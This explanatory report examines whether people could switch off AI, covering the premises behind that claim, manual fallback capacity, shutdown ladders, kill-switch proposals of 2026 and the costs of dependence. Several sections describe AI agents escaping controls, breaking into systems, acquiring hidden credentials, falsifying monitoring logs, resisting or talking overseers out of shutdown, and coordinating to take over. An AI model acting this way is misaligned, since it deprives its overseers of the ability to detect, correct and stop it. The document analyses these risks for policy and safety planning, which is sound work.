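# Could people just switch AI off? The claim and the manual capacity it depends on

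## What does "just switch it off" claim, and what does it take for granted?

"Just switch it off" is a common reply to the worry that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could escape human control. The reasoning is that people can stop these systems because people built them and own the buildings where they run on electricity. The reply combines two claims that speakers seldom distinguish. The first is that people can stop an AI system. The second is that they could then manage without it, and that the hospitals, power grids and payrolls that had come to use it would keep working.

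People say "just switch it off" in reply to worries about misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. They give the same reply to worries about AI "going rogue", the phrase news reports use more often. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, explains that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision, goes rogue when it acts beyond the task it was given. That covers more than misalignment in the alarming sense, since an agent can also overstep by misreading its instructions.

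President Donald Trump gave a prominent version of the "just switch it off" reply in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and warned that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were gambling with everyone's lives. Reporters asked Trump that week whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He said he had none, and that his concern was losing the technology race to China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). In a clip that circulated the same week, he explained why AI going rogue did not trouble him. "We'll always have something to stop them, right? We'll have a little gear," he said, as quoted in Raw Story's *'So striking': Trump's 'little robot' quip amid AI uproar alarms analyst* (2026). In *The scramble to build AI kill switches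 before disaster strikes*, written for the news site Axios, Scribner (2026) quoted a shorter version and interpreted "gear" as a hint at kill switches. A kill switch is any mechanism for quickly stopping an AI system, from revoking its access to cutting a building's power.

That was an offhand remark, but specialists say similar things with more care. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, on how to stop a system locally: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thinks local measures could be enough for the kinds of incidents seen so far, but calls doing the same thing worldwide almost impossible. In December 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said AI systems might soon be dangerous enough that people would have to think seriously about unplugging them. Hastings-Woodhouse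 (2024), in *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, reports his remark and calls "Can't we just switch it off?" a common rebuke to fears about AI. Schmidt's warning and Trump's reassurance both assumed that people would be able to unplug the systems.

### Three things people can mean by it

In its narrowest sense, "just switch it off" can mean stopping one model. A model is the trained program inside an AI system. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. An operator can stop a model for one user, for one company's account or for everybody. Dahlgren's *Just switch it off* goes further and takes switching off to mean deleting the weights, so that nobody can run the model again (which is final only if no other copy exists). The customers of a stopped model may lose very little, because an earlier version or a competitor's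 model can often take over the same afternoon, and they then don't have to do without AI.

A bigger step is to stop a whole data centre (a building full of the computers that run models) or a whole provider (a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that runs models for other people and firms). Somebody cuts the power or the network connection, or the company withdraws its service, and every customer loses it at the same moment, including those whose own use was causing no problem. Some of them can move to another provider, if other providers have enough spare computers.

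Abandonment means ceasing to use AI systems for a function and carrying it on by other means, for a long time or for good. A function here is a job that somebody needs done, such as dispatching ambulances or paying pensions. Abandonment can be partial: a hospital might give up AI for ordering drugs and keep it for typing up notes. It becomes a serious prospect when people stop trusting the replacement systems as well. If a misaligned model came out of training methods that every developer uses, switching to a rival's model would not solve the problem, and nobody could say when it would be safe to go back. Dahlgren's essay is mostly about deleting models, but its closing remark fits abandonment better. Dahlgren writes that in future, turning off AI in a broader sense would require turning off parts of society.

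Evidence for one of these meanings does not necessarily support the next. A technician who unplugs a server has shown that people can stop that server, but not that the firms that relied on it could manage for a year without any AI.

### Stopping the system and living without it

In this invented example, a hospital uses an AI system to schedule its nurses and order its drugs. Every night the system forecasts how many patients each ward will have, draws up a roster that fits nurses' leave and qualifications, and sends orders to a wholesaler so that the pharmacy holds about two days' stock. One Monday a pharmacist notices that the system has been ordering far more of one painkiller than the wards use, and has been altering the stock records so that the totals agree. At 10.15 the IT team uses the kill switch, withdrawing the system's passwords and network access, and by 10.20 the system has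 stopped.

The hospital still needs a roster for Thursday, because the system's last one ends on Wednesday night. Somebody has to know which nurses may work in intensive care, who is on leave and who has already worked six nights in a row. Somebody also has to count the drugs on the shelves, because the records may now be wrong, and work out what to order. Ten years ago, four roster clerks and a stock controller did all this. Most of them have left, and their successors approve the system's proposals, which takes much less knowledge than building a roster from scratch.

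If the hospital gets through the week with a whiteboard, a lot of phone calls and no routine operations, it has used a manual fallback. In a manual fallback, people do what the automated system did and keep the service going, usually at a lower level. This requires manual capacity, which is the necessary staff, skills, procedures and physical controls. The hospital's manual capacity includes the one remaining clerk who remembers the rules for night shifts and a drug cabinet that opens with a key. Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task, reduces manual capacity without anybody deciding that it should.

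Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, told Hall that a factory has one big switch that shuts off all the machines, but that such a switch for AI is still more of an aspiration. Even in a factory, pressing the switch stops production while the owner still has orders to fill.

### The argument in six premises

The reassuring version of the claim is that misaligned AI poses no grave danger to essential services because people could switch it off and carry on. That follows only if about six premises hold.

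1. People can stop the system.
2. People will decide to stop it in time.
3. Enough people can still do the work.
4. Enough uncompromised equipment exists.
5. People can trust the software they use to rebuild.
6. Recovery time is shorter than the tolerable outage.

Vermeer had the premise that people can stop the system in mind with the cable. Stopping it gets harder as it runs in more places. Deciding in time is harder to pin down, because people must both notice the danger and be willing to act. Dahlgren says that users must first realise that a model is dangerous, which could be difficult if it behaves well during testing, and that a company must then accept lost profit and market share. Nitzberg adds that the people in charge might have to act before they have all the information. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School whom Hall also interviewed, thinks that such controls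 depend on companies deciding in advance how they will respond.

The third premise is that there is enough manual capacity, and how much is enough depends on the scale of the work. One clerk who can build a roster is enough for one ward but may not be enough for a whole hospital. The fourth premise concerns equipment, meaning computers, phones, radios, control panels and spare parts. Equipment is compromised when a person or program has changed it so that its owner no longer controls what it does. A compromised computer may appear to work normally, so a hospital with a thousand working machines could still have too few that staff can trust.

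Rebuilding also takes trusted software, meaning software that people have good reason to believe contains no hidden changes. It usually comes from a clean copy, which is a copy of software or data made before the compromise and stored out of its reach. The hospital cannot use last night's backup of the stock records, because it contains the false totals. A backup from the spring may be clean, but it is months out of date. Nobody yet knows in which week the alterations began, so nobody can say which backup is the newest clean one.

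The last premise sets a deadline for the three before it. Recovery time is how long it takes to bring a service back to an acceptable level. Tolerable outage is how long the service can be down or degraded before the harm becomes unacceptable. Recovery time has to be shorter than tolerable outage for each essential function, and a fallback can extend the tolerable outage. Suppose the hospital can bear three days with no new roster, or six weeks of whiteboard rosters with routine operations cancelled, and that hiring and training proper clerks takes a month. The hospital can recover in time only if someone can get the whiteboard rosters running within the first three days, because the training will not be finished by then.

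The argument needs all six premises, so moderate confidence in each gives much less confidence in the whole. Someone who gives each premise a 90 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all six together a chance of 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 per cent. The figure is higher if the premises tend to fail together, up to 90 per cent, and falls to 40 per cent if no two ever fail together. The 90 per cent starting figure is only an illustration. Some premises also hardly matter in a mild case, such as when a hospital can switch to another supplier's system and so does not need its old clerks.

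### Which premises people say aloud

Trump's remark states the first premise and assumes the second. More surprisingly, critics of the claim mostly argue about the same premises. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that AI systems may resist being shut down or may talk their overseers out of it. Dahlgren argues about detection and willingness. Both sides discuss whether the system would stop, and neither states the four premises about what happens afterwards. Vermeer comes closer to those premises when he tells Hall that shutting a system down carries operational as well as competitive costs, since an organisation with a good fallback would have low operational costs. Those costs are also a reason to hesitate before switching a system off.

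People may overlook the hidden premises because they are nearly always true in ordinary life. David Pakman, the commentator whose reaction Raw Story reported, said that Trump's answer would be funny if the subject were robot vacuum cleaners. For robot vacuums, the answer would also be correct. A household that switches off a faulty one has a broom in the cupboard and knows how to use it. The robot has not tampered with the broom, and a dusty floor does no harm for a week, so all six premises hold. The intuition behind "just switch it off" is sound for machines like that, but it becomes a problem when applied to a system that has replaced the manual tools, the people who used them and the businesses that sold them.

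### Giving up AI and giving up computers

A much better defence of the claim than the little gear is that giving up AI does not mean giving up computers. Ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet, a staff database or a payroll program, follows rules that programmers wrote and does not need an AI model to run. If the hospital's AI system stops and everything else keeps working, the hospital can fall back on a clerk with a spreadsheet, which is far better than a clerk with a pencil.

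| Task | AI running | AI off, ordinary computers on | Computers off as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse roster | System drafts it, manager approves | Clerk builds it in a spreadsheet from the staff database | Clerk builds it on paper and phones the nurses |
| Drug orders | System forecasts use and places orders | Pharmacy software reorders when stock falls below a fixed level | Staff count the shelves and phone the wholesaler |
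| Checking a prescription | System reviews the whole patient record | Database warns of known drug interactions | Pharmacist looks the drugs up in a printed book |

Only a few years ago, hospitals worked the way the middle column describes. Many of the people who worked that way are still of working age, the equipment is on the desks, and the programs are familiar. The premises about equipment and software are therefore almost met already, and the premise about skills is much less demanding because the spreadsheet does the arithmetic. A defender who means only this kind of switch-off has a strong case for many functions.

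The case weakens when the AI system cannot be separated from ordinary software. Cutting the power to a data centre stops every program running there, which may include the staff database as well as the model. Ordinary programs can also come to depend on AI. If the wholesaler now takes orders only through its own AI agent, the pharmacy's old software has nowhere to send them. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, was referring to this sort of entanglement when telling Hall that talk of a single switch is reductive, given how many interconnected technologies are involved.

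In the worst case, the AI system has broken into ordinary computers before anybody stops it. This has happened on a small scale. Scribner recounts a 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After such a break-in, switching off the agents does not restore confidence in the machines they reached, so the premises about equipment and software can no longer be taken for granted. The warnings of September 2026 were largely about this harder case. Coxon wrote of systems that could hack anything. Veiga reports that a few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies put more work into safeguards. Pointing to the spreadsheet does not answer either warning unless there is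 some reason to think the AI would leave the spreadsheet alone.

It also matters how many organizations lose their AI at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes many systems fail together. Switching off an AI provider can itself be that cause, if a thousand hospitals buy their scheduling from it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses the term correlated automation failure for cases where many automated systems fail at once, or turn at once against the people they work for. In either case, a hospital that would normally borrow a few roster clerks from another hospital across town can't rely on doing so, because that hospital needs more clerks too.

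## Can an AI system actually be stopped?

People have already stopped a widely used AI system at short notice. At 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government letter ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government apparently believed somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed that this justified a recall but complied, as it explained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It cut off both models for all customers and left its other models running. Both were off by the next evening, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). On 1 July, Bove reported that Fable 5 was available again worldwide, in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*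 (2026).

That supports the first premise, but it was an easy case because Anthropic controlled access to the models, obeyed an order it thought mistaken, and met no resistance from the models. Michael Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", which fits cases like this one. He added that defenders could also isolate a system with existing security tools if they knew where it was running.

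### A ladder of six steps

An AI system is harder to stop when nobody knows where it is, or when the people who know cannot control it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, lists the possible responses in order, from the most precise to the crudest and most expensive.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
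| Voluntary network disconnection and credential revocation | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds passwords or accounts that no human knows about |
| Model shutdown | Developer | Copies already run on computers outside the developer's control |
| Facility shutdown | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchange points, the building's operator | Somebody misses one of many connections, or the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
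| Grid disconnection | Electricity company, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a program uses to access a service. Revoking them locks the program out only of accounts the operator knows about. Colgan and colleagues report that AI agents have already acquired and used credentials their operators did not know about, and that some agents in tests may have been able to evade monitoring. This is some evidence against relying on the first two steps.

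The white paper includes an invented case in which several steps fail together. A mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs it as an agent in a colocation centre, a building where many companies rent space for their computers. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates new credentials under the firm's own billing account. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. Nobody has a full list of the agent's accounts. The licence gives the model's developer no control over the finished agent, so the developer cannot shut it down. That leaves the operator of the building, the internet carriers and the electricity company to stop it.

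Colgan and colleagues point out that the six steps would not fail independently if the system were working against its operators. The same agent could falsify the monitoring, persuade or threaten the people in charge, and break into the computers that carry the shutdown order. If each step had, for illustration, an even chance of failing independently of the others, all six would fail only about once in 64 times. With an agent trying to make several steps fail at once, the chance would be much higher.

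### Why cutting the power is a weak last resort

Colgan and colleagues found that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI system by cutting off its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough. If private firms refused to act, the realistic option would be to go to court, and cutting the power would be a weak fallback at best.

Besides the legal difficulties, officials would first have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the places that could have produced it. Even if officials persuaded the electricity company to cut the supply, they might still need somebody inside the building to turn off the backup generators. In two recent events, data centres lost their connection to the grid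 and kept running on their own supply. Owners install backup power so that a grid failure will not interrupt their customers' work, but it would also keep a misaligned agent running.

Colgan and colleagues examined only US authority and deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system. They note that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. Their finding therefore applies most to cases where the danger is serious but judges, lawyers and executives still expect everybody to follow normal procedure.

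A shutdown also has to be fast, because some agents may be able to set themselves up on other computers before people can detect them and issue an order. The white paper concedes that pulling the plug is unlikely to work in that case. For example, an order that takes two days would come too late for an agent that can move in an hour, though it would be in time for one that needs a week.

### Narrow cuts and broad cuts

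AI has no single off switch, partly because it depends on several layers of technology with different owners. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes kill switches at many levels, from the chips and buildings a system needs to the software and communications through which it acts. At each level, some person or organisation has the technical control needed to carry out a shutdown. CSET calls this party the "intervention owner", who may not be the technology's developer or owner.

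A cut at any level can be narrow or broad. On the network, an engineer can block a single IP address (the number that identifies a device or connection) or sever the links between many addresses. In a data centre, the operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Narrow cuts do less collateral damage but require better information. A narrow cut works well against a criminal who misuses a commercial model through a known account. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, defenders may need several broad cuts at once, which require more people to cooperate.

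Feldgoise and colleagues say that before anyone gives an order, somebody may have to work out where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Answering these questions takes time, and a broad cut is tempting partly because it lets people skip some of them.

The government wanted the June order to exclude only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everybody to be sure of complying, so American customers lost access too.

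Mark Nitzberg suggested a chip-level switch to Hall. Each data-centre chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop if none arrived. The advantage over the Brown ladder is that the authorities could stop the chips without first finding them. The switch would not affect chips without the feature, however, and all chips with it would depend on the same signal, so a fault in that signal could be a common-cause failure that stops harmless systems everywhere.

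### A system that has spread around the world

Vermeer is much less optimistic about a global cutoff than a local one. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), he examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that posed an imminent catastrophic threat and had spread, or was about to spread, worldwide. He considered three options: destroying electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI tools to fight the rogue system.

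A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires and can damage attached electronics. Vermeer estimates that the strongest part of the pulse from one explosion would cover roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 explosions. Many computers might survive, because a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold. The pulse might do more harm to the electricity grid, which people also need. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer thinks such an attack would make sense only against a threat to the survival of the government or of humanity, and only if it hurt the AI more than people's ability to fight back.

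Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but still very harmful. Industrial controls, finance, public safety, traffic control and the armed forces all use it. It would also be hard, because engineers designed the internet to route around damage. One possible target is the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations are headquartered in the United States. Even if the government stopped all 13 servers, copies of their records elsewhere would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI might use the numerical addresses directly.

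Another approach is to make the largest network providers withdraw the routes they announce to each other. That could make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but many of those providers are outside the United States. The internet also has more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 exchange points where networks meet. Vermeer judges that physically disconnecting the whole internet would take too long to be useful, although closing the busiest sites could slow the AI's spread.

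Shutting down the internet would contain the AI but not eradicate it. Copies would remain on the machines they had already reached, and people would have to coordinate the search for them without the internet.

Vermeer's third option is to use AI tools against the rogue AI. One, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find the rogue system and remove it. He considers such tools more likely to work than the other options, and less destructive, but highly speculative. A tool independent enough to defeat the rogue AI might also escape human control, while strict controls might make it too weak to defeat it.

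Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide. His study is preliminary, and it leaves out measures that require cooperation between countries or that act on one place at a time. He thinks that planning before a crisis could make fast, coordinated local and national action possible, with less collateral damage than a single global measure. This is probably the best reply available to an optimist, because a thousand operators who had agreed in advance when and how to unplug their own cables might achieve what no single government could. Vermeer also concludes that prevention matters most if no good remedy exists.

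### Could AI systems put themselves beyond reach?

Vermeer started from an AI that was already everywhere or soon would be. Holden Karnofsky makes a more general argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He argues that enough AI systems working together could escape human shutdown, even if none of them were smarter than a person.

Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. By the estimates Karnofsky uses, whoever trained the first AI with human-level intellectual skills could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The copies could earn money to buy hardware for still more copies. Karnofsky thinks that so many copies would probably find a way to obtain computers that people could not or would not shut down, and could then gather enough resources to overpower humanity. He grants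 that the off switch would make this harder. If people recognised the danger while most of the servers were still in a few places, they could shut those places down and greatly reduce the number of AIs.

This depends on several assumptions. There must be huge numbers of AIs that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can do remotely. They must share an aim that conflicts with human interests, which Karnofsky assumes for his essay. They must also coordinate, ideally with the systems that people were counting on for help, and secure their computers before the warning signs prompt people to respond decisively.

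The argument depends most on the assumption that AI systems would coordinate. If systems from different developers did not cooperate, defenders would still have some AI help they could trust, and there would be far fewer hostile systems. The agents that together broke into Hugging Face are some evidence that AI agents can cooperate in an attack, but that incident involved only a handful of agents, not a worldwide alliance of systems from rival companies. Karnofsky's argument gives a reason not to treat the off switch as permanent, since it could stop working as AI systems become more numerous and skilled. It does not weaken the case for stopping a single misbehaving system today.

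### The proposals of 2026

Politicians in several places have taken up the idea of a kill switch. The most detailed bill is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Lieu's office argued that the law was needed partly because the government had had to make awkward use of an export law to stop Anthropic's models in June.

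*AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) explains that one trigger for an order would be a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Another would be unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

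The Act would apply to fairly few systems. Training must have cost more than $100 million in computing, and an operator offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports these figures and also describes a gap in the bill, which excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others. The Hugging Face break-in, which Lieu's office cited as a reason for the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model.

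In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends; otherwise its supporters will have to reintroduce it in January. Feldgoise and colleagues list two more congressional proposals for AI kill switches, Senate bill S. 5417 and one from Representative Tom Kean.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that instructs experts to consider a shutoff but does not itself require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that Newsom had vetoed a kill switch two years earlier. Five days after the order, Newsom named four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House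 science office. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that they will advise on recommendations that may include a compulsory emergency shutoff and independent inspectors inside AI companies.

The British government, by contrast, rejected calls for a kill switch that same month, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The remark in the headline refers to superintelligent systems created in the United States. A British switch could stop computers in Britain but not an American system running on American computers, and any country that hosts only a small share of the world's AI faces the same difficulty.

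Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it. This is a little unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would at least require large developers to keep a working switch. But that switch belongs to the model-shutdown step of the ladder, and it would not help much in the white paper's hypothetical case. The mid-sized firm would probably earn too little from its agent for the Act to apply, and the developer of the original model would have no control over the agent.

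### After the system stops

Suppose a court order gets the colocation centre in that case shut down. The agent is no longer running there, but the credentials it created may still work, and any copy elsewhere could use them. A few hundred organisations have to find out what the agent changed on their computers, and they can't rely on the firm's logs because the agent falsified them.

When an AI system is stopped, some organisations also lose a tool they use every day. In June, Anthropic's customers could still use other models, so the stop put little pressure on anyone's manual capacity. A longer or wider stop would put much more pressure on it. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* advises chief information officers, who manage companies' computer systems, to consider the ability to slow or stop AI when they negotiate contracts with suppliers. A contract clause may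 settle who can stop the system and how, but the customer also needs a way to carry on the work without it.

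## Why might people hesitate to stop a system they depend on?

If an organisation has no other way to do its work, its managers may delay stopping a misbehaving system because stopping it would itself hurt patients, customers or staff. They may do so even when they know about the problem, the switch works, and they have the authority and knowledge to use it. This worry concerns the second premise, that people will decide to stop the system in time.

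### An old argument from an unwelcome source

A famous version of the worry comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber. He supposed that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people. People would then let the machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, without knowingly handing over power or having it seized from them. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for any human to make intelligently. People could not then turn the machines off, because they would be "so dependent on them that turning them off would amount to suicide".

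The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read it in a partial preprint that Kurzweil gave him in 1998. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls that the book revealed who wrote the passage only on the next page. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy called the bombings murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he still saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

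Joy took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, who replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about humans merging with robots. His reply would be less comforting as an answer to Kaczynski, who expected dependence to build up through slow changes that people get used to.

The passage assumes more than is needed to justify the worry. A hospital can depend on a rostering system that is no cleverer than the clerks it replaced, if the clerks have gone. "Suicide" is also too strong a word for most functions, since a hospital without its system would suffer badly but probably survive. A more modest claim is that stopping a system does more harm as the alternatives to it disappear, even if nobody chose to become dependent.

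A shutdown does the same harm whoever orders it, even if it is the system itself. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers AI systems that try to shut themselves down. In one scenario, such a system eventually succeeds after failing to shut down for so long that people have come to depend on it, possibly for their existence.

### What makes a system hard to unplug

In 2023 Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, visited Britain's Foreign Office, where officials asked him whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. He answered with six properties that can make a system hard to unplug:

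- **Rapidity:** it gains power faster than people can react.
- **Imperceptibility:** people fail to notice its growing power or its harmful aims.
- **Robustness:** it has enough redundancy to keep running when some of its parts fail.
- **Dependence:** stopping it would damage other things that people value.
- **Defence:** it can resist or deter a shutdown, for example through hacking, propaganda or legal protection.
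- **Expansionism:** it copies itself or grows.

Sourbut thinks that enough of any one property can make a system very hard to unplug. Dependence can do this even if the system doesn't resist and has no harmful aim. He compares a system people depend on to a bank that is "too big to fail", meaning that its failure would cause serious collateral damage.

Switching off a system that people depend on causes damage, which makes it less attractive to whoever is deciding. People who could lose a livelihood, an essential service or just a comfort also have a reason to oppose the decision. Sourbut asks who the "we" in "we can unplug it" are. A government, a hospital, its patients and the company that sells the system may all want different things. He points out that people struggle to agree on giving up fossil fuels even though the danger is relatively clear, and expects agreement to be harder when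 the danger is ambiguous.

Sourbut expected dependence to cause the most immediate trouble of the six properties. He thought emotional dependence might matter as much as economic dependence, because people who regard an AI system as a friend or partner may fight to keep it running. Developers competing for customers also have an incentive to make their systems hard to do without.

### The right to stop and the ability to stop

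Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish the formal right to stop a system from the practical ability to do so. Their conceptual failure-mode analysis examines how harm could spread and how the barriers against it could fail, and contains no new data. They argue that an organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access to the machines but find stopping harder and harder because it has no workable alternative. Their proposed test is whether people could reverse the delegation in practice.

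They list six influences on the practical ability to intervene. People must be able to find the dangerous process, observe what it does, get authority to act and isolate the right components. The other two are how far important functions depend on the system and whether an independent fallback exists. Disconnecting a cable isolates the system and a court order gives people authority to act, but neither reduces dependence on the system or supplies the missing fallback.

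In February 2026, President Trump told most US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models without safeguards against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. He gave the Pentagon six months because the technology was already embedded in military platforms, as PBS reported. Ma (2026) adds that Anthropic was one of the few AI companies allowed to work in classified settings. The president had the same formal right to order all these agencies to stop, but the Pentagon was less able to do so quickly.

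Before the order, one official conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because competitors were behind in specialised government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). After the order, Air Force Times (2026) reported that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope that the two sides would settle. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

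Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimates that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but that retraining the people who rely on the old model would take much longer. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in late September, seven months after the order (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The ruling supported the Pentagon's right to stop using Claude, but its staff had already done most of the practical work by then.

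### How dependence changes the decision

A simple calculation shows why reasonable people might wait. All the numbers in it are invented. Let *p* be the chance that a system causes a disaster if it keeps running, *L* the loss from that disaster, and *C* the cost of stopping the system. If stopping would prevent the disaster, it is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / *L*.

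The same rule tells somebody planning a picnic whether the chance of rain justifies hiring a tent.

Suppose the disaster would do 100 units of harm. If stopping the system does 2 units of harm, people should stop it once the risk of disaster passes 2 per cent. If the switch and the disaster stay the same but dependence raises the harm from stopping to 30 units, the same people, reasoning in the same way, will wait until the risk passes 30 per cent.

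At a risk of 20 per cent, letting the system run does 20 units of damage on average and stopping it does 30, so the rule favours waiting and nobody in this example is being reckless. The mistake, if there was one, came earlier, when people let stopping become more damaging. Kaczynski's "suicide" is the extreme case, in which stopping does as much damage as the disaster. *C* / *L* then equals 1, and stopping would not be worthwhile even if disaster were certain.

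Losing manual capacity makes a shutdown more harmful mainly by prolonging the outage. Suppose the hospital from the earlier example suffers 1 unit of harm for each day it goes without proper rosters and drug orders. If it still has experienced clerks, it is back to normal in two days, after 2 units of harm. Without them, it needs about a month to hire and train new ones, and the harm reaches about 30 units. A whiteboard fallback that prevents four-fifths of the daily harm would reduce that total to about 6.

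| Situation when the system stops | Harm per day | Days | Cost of stopping | Risk at which to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced clerks take over | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2% |
| No clerks, but a whiteboard fallback | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 6% |
| No clerks and no fallback | 1 | 30 | 30 | 30% |

As its clerks lose their skills, the hospital moves towards the bottom row of the table, even while it still employs them. The difference is probably larger than the table shows, because the daily harm rises once an outage lasts longer than the hospital can tolerate.

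The rule also assumes that stopping prevents the whole loss. If the system has already copied itself, or has corrupted records that other people are using, stopping it might prevent only half. Stopping then saves at most 50 units, so under the rule a hospital that would lose 30 units by stopping should wait until the risk reaches 60 per cent. This is an unpleasant result, because a system may be more dangerous once it has begun to spread.

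### Uncertain evidence and divided losses

In practice nobody knows *p*. Suppose one adviser puts the risk at 10 per cent and another at 50 per cent. If stopping would cause a loss of 2 units, both advise stopping and their disagreement doesn't matter. If the loss would be 30 units, the first advises waiting and the second advises stopping, so the managers have to settle the disagreement before they can decide. Managers therefore need much less agreement about the evidence when stopping causes little loss.

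Settling the argument takes time. If new findings double the estimated risk every week, starting from 2 per cent, the estimate reaches 32 per cent after four weeks. A hospital with good clerks would stop the system at about the start of that period, and a hospital without them at the end. An agent that needed one week to set itself up on other computers would escape the second hospital but perhaps not the first. Waiting is still tempting, because next week's findings might clear the system.

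False alarms add to the reluctance. When the risk is 2 per cent, 49 out of 50 stops are unnecessary. People may forgive an unnecessary stop that caused two days of inconvenience, but a manager who cancelled a month of operations over a danger that never appeared would have to justify the decision without being able to show that it had prevented a disaster.

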